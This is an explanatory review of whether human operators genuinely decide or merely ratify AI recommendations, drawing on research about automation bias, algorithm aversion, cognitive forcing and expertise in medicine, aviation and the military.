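# Deciding or Ratifying: Whether a Human Operator Chose or Only Approved an AI Recommendation

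## What separates a decision from an approval

Many organisations now let an AI system recommend an action and require a person, the operator, to approve it before anything happens. Hospitals do this with scans, banks with loans and armies with targets. The recommendation may be a score, a ranking, a label, a draft or a proposed action. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which software analyses a head CT scan, highlights a suspect region and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and a radiologist reviews the result. Suppose the software is right and the radiologist clicks "approve". She may have gone through the scan slice by slice, ready to reject the finding if the suspect region turned out to be an artefact. Or she may have seen the highlighted region, remembered that the software is usually right, and clicked. The hospital's log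 entry and the patient's treatment are the same in both cases.

A radiologist who would have rejected a false finding has decided. One who would have clicked regardless has ratified.

### In the loop, on the loop

The usual vocabulary does not capture that difference. With a "human in the loop", nothing happens until a person approves. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by default, and a person watches and can step in. A "decision support system" is software that informs or recommends but leaves the formal choice to a person; the CT software is one, and it puts the radiologist in the loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop terms altogether. They point out that a control loop sends signals back to their source, and that most decision systems have no such return path. Without that meaning, the phrase suggests safety but does not specify what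 the person does.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" but define them causally. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process yields no output without their contribution. A person on the loop is a switch, because the process runs by itself but they can redirect it. An older scale of automation puts these arrangements at adjacent levels. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it does so unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind, because if the human does nothing, the process stops at level five but continues at level six.

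Under this taxonomy, a mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it has become, so the radiologist is in the loop even if she didn't study the scan. Being in the loop means that the treatment depended on her click, which leaves open whether she based that click on the scan. Baum and Laux likewise say that someone who must approve every case, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but oversees nothing.

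### The counterfactual

Let D = f(E, R) be the operator's final choice, where E is the evidence about the case and R is the AI's recommendation. The operator decides if some different evidence E′ would change their choice while the recommendation stayed the same, so that f(E′, R) ≠ f(E, R). The operator ratifies if they follow the recommendation whatever the evidence, so that f(E, R) = R for every E.

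E can change while R stays fixed, even though the software computes R from the scan. This happens when the software errs, and the recommendation is still "haemorrhage" although the scan shows healthy tissue.

| Recommendation | Does the operator assess the evidence? | Final choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | Approves | Correct |
| Right | No | Approves | Correct |
| Wrong | Yes | Overrides | Correct |
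| Wrong | No | Approves | Wrong |

Whenever R is right, the two operators look identical. If the software is right in 98 cases out of 100, only two cases can distinguish them. The table also assumes that the assessing operator catches every error, but a real one misses some. So an approval, whether of a correct finding or a mistake, does not prove whether anyone looked.

The definition also admits of degrees. A radiologist might notice that the scan belongs to a different patient and yet never notice a small bleed that the software missed. She decides with respect to gross errors and ratifies with respect to subtle ones. (An operator who rejects everything, or tosses a coin, does neither.)

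One possible measure of deciding is how much the operator contributes to outcomes. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Douer and Meyer used information theory to build such a measure and found that the human's comparative share is often low, even in designs that give the human major functions. In their later experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), people classified items with an automated aid, and the model's predictions correlated strongly with both what participants contributed and how responsible they felt.

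However, an operator who decides can still have a low measured contribution. In the notation above, a natural measure of contribution is the conditional mutual information I(D; E | R), which is how much the evidence helps to predict the final choice for someone who already knows the recommendation. This is zero for an operator who ratifies. A flawless operator answering a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely, scores 1 bit when working alone. With software that is right 98% of the time, she scores about 0.14 bits because she nearly always ends up agreeing with it, even though she is just as ready to reject a bad recommendation.

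### What an operator needs in order to decide

Some operators could not decide even if they tried. Douer and Meyer raise the clearest case, in which everything a person knows about an event comes through the system. If an operator learns about the event only through the recommendation, her decision cannot vary with the event while the recommendation stays the same. To decide, she needs information that does not depend on the recommendation, the competence and time to interpret it, and the authority to refuse the recommendation without being punished.

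Similar lists appear across the literature, with small differences. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risk, requires adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) require causal power and epistemic access, which largely overlap with those conditions. They also require self-control and intentions that fit the role, so a capable overseer who is unwilling to make the effort is not effective. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) adds that the approver must be able to see objections and request further checks, or the checkpoint risks becoming a formality.

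Authority to refuse is probably the easiest of these to grant on paper and withhold in practice. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI at work, a worker describes someone who visits once a week to "check if we are properly following the system". Workers there can lose the authority to refuse without anyone forbidding an override, because they have to explain disagreeing with the system but not agreeing with it.

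These conditions are necessary but far from sufficient. A rested expert with the full scan and an hour to spare may still approve a recommendation without evaluating it, and experts are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. The conditions are still useful because an outsider can check them without knowing what the operator was thinking. If any of them is entirely missing, the operator only ratified the recommendation, even if she sincerely believes she made the decision.

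### Formal and real authority

Economists met the same split inside firms. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. In their model a boss may approve one project or none. With probability p she studies the options and picks her favourite, worth B to her. Otherwise she depends on a subordinate, who is informed with probability q and proposes his own favourite. That project is worth αB to her on average, where α runs up to 1 and measures how well their interests match. If studying costs her g(p), her expected payoff is

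pB + (1 − p)qαB − g(p).

Before subtracting the effort of studying, the boss gains B(1 − qα) by studying for certain instead of not at all. That is 75% of B when q and α are both 0.5, but under 10% when both are 0.95. A boss who has not studied does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, since some of the alternatives are bad enough that choosing blind would be worse, so he has real authority even though she keeps formal authority.

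If an AI system takes the subordinate's place, the model implies that the approver has less reason to check recommendations as the system gets better at making them. The model does not assume that anyone is lazy or biased. Overload and urgency also reduce checking.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites the 1997 paper for a general rule that people who approve proposals tend to ratify them, and applies it to staff who authorise AI agents' plans. This slightly overstates the paper's result. Its theoretical model shows only that a poorly informed boss ratifies when the subordinate's interests are close enough to hers. The same model predicts that an operator will investigate for herself if information is easy for her to get or the system's objective visibly differs from hers.

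### Three cases in the middle

Sometimes the operator follows the recommendation because she has good reason to think it better than her own judgement. Philosophers call the strong form of this pre-emption, in which an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that people treat calculators this way all the time. The argument for doing so rests on track records. Suppose the software is right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%, on a yes-or-no question, with independent errors. They disagree in 23 cases out of 100, and the software is right in 19 of those. A doctor who follows her own judgement whenever they disagree loses fifteen percentage points of accuracy.

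Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts much of this but rejects pre-emption, arguing that the output should count as a weighty reason among others. The user defers by default, but not when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. An operator who follows this rule does decide, in a weak sense, because some changes in E would change D. But staying able to recognize these exceptions takes effort, especially the last. To notice that the software knew nothing of the patient's earlier surgery, the doctor has to read the file, which is the work that deference was supposed to save.

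Decisions are harder to classify when the operator is persuaded by an argument the AI supplies, as modern systems may do. If the argument leads her to check the scan, her decision rests on the evidence. If she reads only the argument, she has still followed the recommendation, though with more conviction, because the argument is part of it. The test is whether an equally fluent argument for a wrong recommendation would also have convinced her. Supplying explanations does not remove this worry; *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* reports that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved joint performance. In some settings, the evidence and the recommendation cannot be separated. Baum and Laux describe a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay and could not form the same judgement without it, so the counterfactual gives no clear answer.

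Sometimes the operator chooses from a menu the AI has drawn up. Tony Bader, a technology executive writing in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), gives the example of a recruiter who reviews an AI-generated shortlist. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), drawing on Aghion and Tirole, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. Such cases are best treated as two choices. If the software picks five candidates out of two hundred, the recruiter may well decide among the five, but she only ratifies the rejection of the other 195.

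People do not seem to feel that loss. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency showed six possible actions, of which a simulated AI left six, four, two or one selectable. After a final crash that no available action could prevent, participants with one option felt less responsible than the rest. Those with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. Two options were enough for people to feel that the choice was theirs, even though the AI had blocked the other four. In this study, the AI blocked only bad options. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the effect with pseudo-choices, which look like alternatives but resolve nothing. Participants could always reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

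### When ratifying is the better policy

None of this shows that ratifying is wrong. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, cites the US Navy's instructions to F/A-18 pilots, who must keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, "attempt to remain out of the loop" and watch closely, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the AI outperformed the humans, combining them reduced accuracy. In the drone experiment, participants did better only when the software left them no choice to make.

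An organisation that wants its operators only to ratify recommendations should say so, as the Navy did in its written instruction. Responsibility for the result should then rest with whoever selected the system, tested it and judged that nobody needed to check its output, rather than with the operator. Undeclared ratification is worse than either declared ratification or a real decision by the operator, because management trusts the software on the grounds that an operator reviews it, while the operator trusts it because management approved it. Organisations have a motive to leave ratification undeclared, since some laws treat a decision differently once a human has taken part.

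*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human can take the blame for a system over which they had little control, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs a crash. One of the paper's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, so operators inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and the operators shut off the pumps that were cooling the reactor. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators did make the error, but they based their decision on the evidence that the designers had given them.

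Experiments suggest that people generally tend to place responsibility on the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loans, without being told which member was at fault. Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. The scenarios were imagined and involved teammates rather than a person approving a recommendation, so the size of the effect may not carry over to operators. The data favoured the explanation that participants saw the AI as having less autonomy and so looked to the human as the one who could have acted differently. That explanation seems likely to carry over, but an operator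 who only ratifies may not have been able to act differently. In the drone study, participants left with one option felt less responsible for the crash, but they did not hold the developer more responsible.

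## How a recommendation displaces the operator's own judgement

An operator who has the evidence, time and authority to decide, and intends to use them, can still end up ratifying a recommendation because it changes how she looks at the case. For example, a radiologist may read a mammogram after software has suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks.

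The suggestion gives the radiologist a starting point, and her own estimate tends to stay near it. Psychologists call this anchoring. In the classic demonstration, published in 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65, although the number had no bearing on the question. An AI recommendation usually carries information about the case, so some movement towards it is justified, but the radiologist cannot easily tell how much of her own movement was justified.

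The suggestion also steers her search. If the software rates the image as suspicious, she looks for something suspicious, and in an image full of ambiguous shadows she will often find it. She spends less time on areas the software left unmarked.

An operator who still disagrees has to overcome self-doubt as well as explain herself. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), an account of early research on cockpit automation, suggests that a pilot whose computer contradicts his instruments may suspect that he has fallen behind events rather than that the computer has failed. It adds that people tend to defer to a computer as they would to an authority, especially if they think it is smarter than they are.

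An operator often never gets as far as disagreeing with a recommendation, because she relies on it instead of checking it. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and other fields, looking at how much work it takes to verify the advice. They found automation bias even in single tasks, typically diagnosis, where verifying was laborious, although the prevailing view had been that it arises only when people handle several tasks at once. This makes sense, since checking a diagnosis properly can mean making it again from scratch. Their evidence is patchy, though, because few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

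The combined effect can be very large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other forty, twelve were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The results show that even expert readers will give up ratings they can normally get right. They don't predict error rates in a clinic, because a deployed product would presumably not be wrong in 30% of cases.

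### Following bad advice and missing what nobody flagged

Researchers distinguish two errors that result. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong recommendation, as Dratsch's radiologists did. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared. Omissions are easy to overlook in an approval process because there is no recommendation to approve or reject.

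Errors of omission and commission can both come from automation bias, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, trace to using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Complacency is narrower. A complacent operator assumes that all is well, so she monitors too little, attends to other work and mostly makes errors of omission. Automation bias also covers the operator who pays full attention to the case but gives the machine's answer too much weight. The two overlap a good deal in practice, but they call for different remedies. Adding an alarm or removing a second task may cure complacency but do nothing for an operator who looked carefully and then deferred.

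### The cockpit experiments

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring by the 1990s. According to Aviation Today, Mosier and Skitka had airline pilots fly simulated trips during which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available.

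That experiment had no comparison group without the computer. Skitka and her colleagues included one in a study published in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students "flew" eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

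Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct reading was on their screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events against 83.68 for the others. The aid was right about the remaining 88 events and helped a lot with those, so removing it to prevent automation bias would have made overall performance worse. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) found the same trade-off in a medical task. Participants acted on incorrect alerts and missed prescribing errors when the software raised no alert, but correct alerts greatly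 reduced prescribing errors. The experiment also complicates Lyell and Coiera's suggestion that mental load drives the bias, since neither interruptions nor more complex tasks made any difference.

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 more students. A second crew member did not help, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen or telling students during training that they must verify. Only explicit teaching about the two kinds of error had an effect. It reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 out of six under the ordinary training to 2.59, but it did not reduce omissions.

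People who followed an instrument they knew to be fallible over gauges they knew to be perfect might not have looked at the gauges, or might have looked and discounted them. They might also have looked without taking in the reading, which is hard to tell apart from not looking. To separate these explanations, Skitka removed the need to look by having seventy students read about an aircraft in trouble whose computer indicated a fault in engine 1 while its gauges indicated a fault in engine 2. The students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with the stated reliability of each source varying. They generally went with whichever source was more reliable, and their average score was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always trust the gauges) to +1 (always trust the computer).

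Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from failing to check. This inference is reasonable for gauges, which give a clear reading that anybody can compare with the computer's. It is less certain when the competing evidence is the operator's impression of a blurry image or a faint sound, which comes with no reliability figure.

### Why dependable systems get less scrutiny

People supervising automation make more careless errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to findings reviewed by Lyell and Coiera. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the best-known experiment in 1993. Their participants supervised an automated engine monitor while steering and managing fuel. After about twenty minutes, those whose monitor had constant reliability detected its failures much less often than those whose monitor alternated between more and less reliable periods.

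Inattention is the usual explanation, but a rational operator would also check a better system less, like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. Let r be the probability that the recommendation is right, d the chance that a check would catch an error, L the loss from an uncaught error and c the cost of checking. Checking pays when

(1 − r)dL > c.

If r, the probability that a recommendation is correct, rises from 90% to 99%, the benefit of each check falls to a tenth, while the effort stays the same. The operator has to learn r from experience. If she starts with no opinion and sees n correct recommendations and no wrong ones, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next one is wrong at 1/(n + 2). That is one in ten after eight correct recommendations and one in a hundred after 98. If the system has periods of poor performance, she keeps seeing new errors, so she keeps checking.

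On this account, an operator who checks a better system less carefully is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose one system errs in ten cases out of a hundred and the operator catches eight of the errors, while another errs in one case out of a hundred and she has a one-in-five chance of catching it. Two errors per hundred cases get through with the first system, and an average of 0.8 with the second. But she loses her usefulness as a safeguard if the better system suddenly gets worse, because her estimate of r is based on past cases.

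Rational learning doesn't explain everything, however. The students in Skitka's study underestimated how often their aid was right, putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Some of this may also have been reasonable, because the joystick task needed constant attention and mistakes had no consequences for them. But students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (0.66). That looks more like social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, than a calculation about accuracy.

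People also do not always learn from evidence that a recommendation is wrong. Khusainov (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute with 223 doctors in total. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug, while an AI system classed each fictional patient as more or less likely to respond. After each choice, they learned whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following the AI's classification even though the outcomes contradicted it, and in one experiment they failed to notice that the drug did not work at all.

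### Forty-eight doctors and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues ran the most direct test of what happens when a trusted system deteriorates, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026 as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The paper calls them all physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its recommendations by hand and made them worse in steps over four blocks of ten recordings.

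Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half had to listen, classify the sound and rate their confidence before the recommendation appeared, and could then revise their answer. This procedure, called cognitive forcing, makes the operator think before accepting a recommendation. It also let the researchers measure how well these doctors did unaided.

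| Block | AI accuracy | Doctors' final accuracy, both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.45%, below the AI |
| 2 | 60% | Above the AI, below unaided doctors |
| 3 | 50% | Above the AI, below unaided doctors |
| 4 | 0% | 58.33%, above the AI, below unaided doctors |

In the last block, the AI was wrong about every recording and there were only two possible answers, so doctors could answer correctly only by overriding it. They followed its wrong advice about 42% of the time. Anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong in this block could have scored 100% by reversing each recommendation.

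When the researchers asked afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. This was even though the researchers had paired each sound in the last block with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

Participants who judged first did worse in that block, with a final accuracy of 52.08%, close to chance, against 64.58% for those who saw the recommendation first. Yet their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks, even on mismatched pictures, so the recordings had not become too hard for them. They had often reached the right answer by themselves and then gave it up when the AI disagreed.

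Schlicker and colleagues suggest confidence as a possible reason. As disagreements with the AI accumulated, the doctors' confidence in their first judgements fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those judgements were no worse. They seem to have doubted themselves first, which was understandable given what they had been told, since the source with the better record is usually right when two disagree. But a doctor who is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the AI's, would disagree with it on about three recordings out of ten in the first block and eight out of ten in the last. That increase should have made her question the 96% figure. Because the trial sequence included no feedback on the correct answers, she could only have inferred which of them was failing from the pattern of disagreement.

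The gap between the groups in the last block is weaker evidence than it might seem. It was 1.25 recordings out of ten, with 24 people in each group and wide variation within both. In a simple comparison based on the published means and standard deviations, the gap is about 1.75 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The change in accuracy across the four blocks differed significantly between the groups, but overall accuracy did not. A cautious reading is that judging first did not help, and that whether it did harm is still open. Tiredness may have contributed, because every participant met the blocks in the same order. Real systems also rarely decline from 90% to zero within forty cases.

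### When does judging first help?

Earlier evidence had been more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose ingredient substitutions that would make meals lower in carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to wait for the advice, ask for it, or commit to their own answer first. Taken together, these three designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice compared with showing the explanation immediately. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. De Jong and colleagues reported in 2025 that partial explanations, which leave the user to work out the rest, can also reduce overreliance.

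The two results conflict less than they appear to if forcing a first judgement affects only some of the steps by which a recommendation displaces judgement. It prevents anchoring, since there is nothing yet to anchor on, and it ensures that the operator has looked at the evidence. Someone who would otherwise have skipped the check may therefore catch the error. But it doesn't make disagreeing with the system any easier. The doctors in the heart-sound trial had already done the check, and their problem was choosing between what they had heard and a system with an advertised accuracy of 96%. A first judgement might have made this harder by making it visible whenever they disagreed with the system.

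The tasks differed in a way that fits this explanation. A person who wonders whether an ingredient is low in carbohydrates can draw on everyday knowledge, and the AI's explanation gives her something specific to doubt. The heart-sound AI gave only "normal" or "abnormal". A doctor who disagreed could replay the recording but had no new evidence to settle the matter. Other differences could also explain the results. Buçinca and colleagues pooled three kinds of forcing, used different participants, and did not have the AI collapse midway. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time with the same people, so the explanation remains a conjecture. If it is right, a hospital that requires a first judgement should also decide what happens when the doctor and the software disagree. It could, for instance, send those cases to a second reader who has seen neither answer.

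### The opposite error

Operators can also reject recommendations that they should have followed. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this algorithm aversion in 2015. Their participants chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or to a human's, and they forgave the human's mistakes more readily than the algorithm's. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human.

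In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI was right on 90% of the recordings, so the doctors could have scored 90% by approving everything. They scored 81.45%. They must therefore have rejected correct advice on at least 8.55% of the recordings, and on more if they caught any of the AI's mistakes. The same doctors were too sceptical of a good system at the start and too trusting of a useless one at the end, and their attitude to AI in general can't explain both. They did adjust their trust, but much too slowly, and based on a poor idea of which recommendations were wrong.

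Aversion is not universal, either. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, while experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight and lost accuracy as a result. Doctors may since have become more accepting. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they thought the source was an AI or a human specialist. This rules out a strong prejudice in either direction, at least in that setting, but it does not show whether the doctors adopted good advice more often than bad.

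People trying to cure automation bias can easily mistake making operators more suspicious for making them better at checking. Suspicious operators may also make the opposite error and reject correct recommendations. If an AI makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations about patients and 90 are right, an operator who approves them all gets 90 cases right. If a stern warning about automation bias then leads her to catch six of the ten errors but also reject nine correct recommendations, she gets 87 right. The patients are slightly worse off, even though she now exercises judgement.

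To avoid this, she needs to know which recommendations to doubt. In a controlled study with 272 participants, Wang (2026, *Beyond Confidence Scores*) compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs. Stating its overall accuracy, as Schlicker and colleagues did and as most products do, did not improve decisions. Decisions did improve when participants saw how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases, especially where the AI was confident and wrong. Participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system better, and Wang takes this as a sign that people learn when to rely on a system through exposure to it rather than from explanations.

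## What familiarity and training change

If people learn when to rely on an AI through exposure to it, operators should get better at this with time. Whether they do depends on what they have become familiar with. A radiologist may have expertise in the task from thirty years of reading mammograms, but only a week's experience with the hospital's new detection software. She may also use AI often in general, asking a chatbot for recipes every evening, and still know almost nothing about the technology, having never learned how engineers train a neural network.

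Familiarity and training can make an operator more or less likely to check a recommendation. Checking is worthwhile when (1 − r)dL > c. Expertise in the task raises d, her chance of catching an error if she checks, and probably lowers c, the effort of checking. Experience with a dependable system raises her estimate of r, how often it is right, so she checks less. Knowledge of AI might help her guess which recommendations to doubt, such as those about patients unlike the ones in the training data. General use of AI may only lead her to expect a system to be as reliable as others she has used, without evidence that it is.

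### A curve that rises and falls

The largest experiment on knowledge and general use of AI surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked them to sort pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds of seven or ten seconds each, with part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

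Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's AI background on an index that combined a short quiz, exposure to AI through news, friends or work, and use of AI applications and programming. They expected complete novices to distrust the AI, people with a little knowledge to overrate both the AI and their own understanding, and people with a lot of knowledge to know its limits. Their statistical model is consistent with these expectations. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice is 20% for someone with no AI background, 25% for someone in the middle of the index and 16% for someone at the top.

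The falling half of this curve is less secure than the rising half. The published coefficients put the peak at an index of about 0.42, while three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The 16% corresponds to a score of 1, which nobody reached. Around 0.9, the top of the actual range, the same coefficients give about 19%, close to where the curve began. (The raw averages do turn down earlier, at around 0.3.)

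Horowitz and Kahn counted a switch whether the advice was right or wrong, so a high switching rate could mean overreliance or sensible use of a helpful aid. An appendix has better evidence. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background grew. If this result holds up, people with more AI background are better at choosing when to change their minds, which is more useful than simply being suspicious of the advice.

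### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features settled the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians.

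The first pair of figures understates how often people gave in, because the denominators are too big. The 3.9% for cadets is 20 of 516 trials, and the 9.0% for civilians is 143 of 1,592. Kahn and colleagues describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice, and 702 civilians about 1,560. The totals therefore seem to include all trials with AI advice, even the half in which the advice was right and couldn't mislead anyone. Counting only the trials with wrong advice gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

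A regression in the same paper gives almost exactly the same result. It uses only the 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusts for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex. The rates are 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%). The rates roughly double because the regression leaves out the trials with correct advice; the adjustment changes them very little.

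The same arithmetic undermines the finding about correct advice. Cadets would have "rejected" it in 229 of roughly 258 trials and civilians in 718 of roughly 796, about nine in ten for both groups. That is hard to believe of cadets who had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. More likely, the count includes every trial in which the participant did not switch, even when the AI had just confirmed their first answer and they had nothing to reject. The near-identical rates are therefore poor evidence that the groups were equally averse to algorithms.

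The gap between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice looks real, but the regression does not support familiarity with AI as the explanation. Cadets scored higher on the AI background index (0.41 against 0.25), but the index had no significant effect, while being a cadet cut the odds of following wrong advice by about 60%. As far as these data show, cadets who knew more about AI were no safer than those who knew less, and something the index does not measure protected them.

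That null result has a weakness of its own, since the regression fits a straight line and would miss a curve that rises and then falls. But the curve doesn't rescue the simple story either. The cadets' average of 0.41 sits almost exactly at the peak of the curve fitted to the 9,000 adults, where people should be most easily swayed. (The two studies weight the index slightly differently, so the match is approximate.)

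Skill at the task may be a better explanation. The civilians got 52% of the practice aircraft right, which is close to guessing when there are two possible answers. Somebody who is guessing loses nothing on average by taking advice, so many of the civilians' switches may have been reasonable. Practice scores had no significant effect in the regression, but it is a poor test of skill because of how errors are counted. A participant counts as misled only after first being right, with probability a, and then giving up the right answer, with probability s, so the measured error rate is a × s. Skill raises a and should lower s, so the two effects can cancel out. If practice scores are a fair guide to a, the cadets gave up a correct answer about 10% of the time and the civilians about 35%.

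Training may still have contributed. Participants read either that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that its testing was still under way. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser (8.5% against 4.6%), while civilians switched at almost the same rate for both (11.7% against 11.4%). Cadets were also less inclined to believe that AI is more accurate than humans. A military academy might teach these habits, and Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as an effect of training. But because the study compared cadets with civilians rather than with untrained cadets, it can't separate the effect of training from that of the kind of person who gets into West Point.

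Other differences could matter too. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Of the 529 cadets their course director emailed, 236 volunteered, and they received a little course credit. Nobody in either group faced consequences for misidentifying an aircraft. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

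### Expertise in the task

Medical studies isolate expertise better because researchers can show the same images to junior and senior readers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues divided radiologists into three levels of experience. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also divided its nine readers into three levels. They looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without an AI that sometimes flagged a harmless vessel.

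| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly: AI right → AI wrong | Scans with a false AI finding that readers rated unremarkable: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

The three groups of mammogram readers scored within three points of each other when the AI's suggestions were correct, and experience made a clear difference only when the AI was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary further tests in a clinic.

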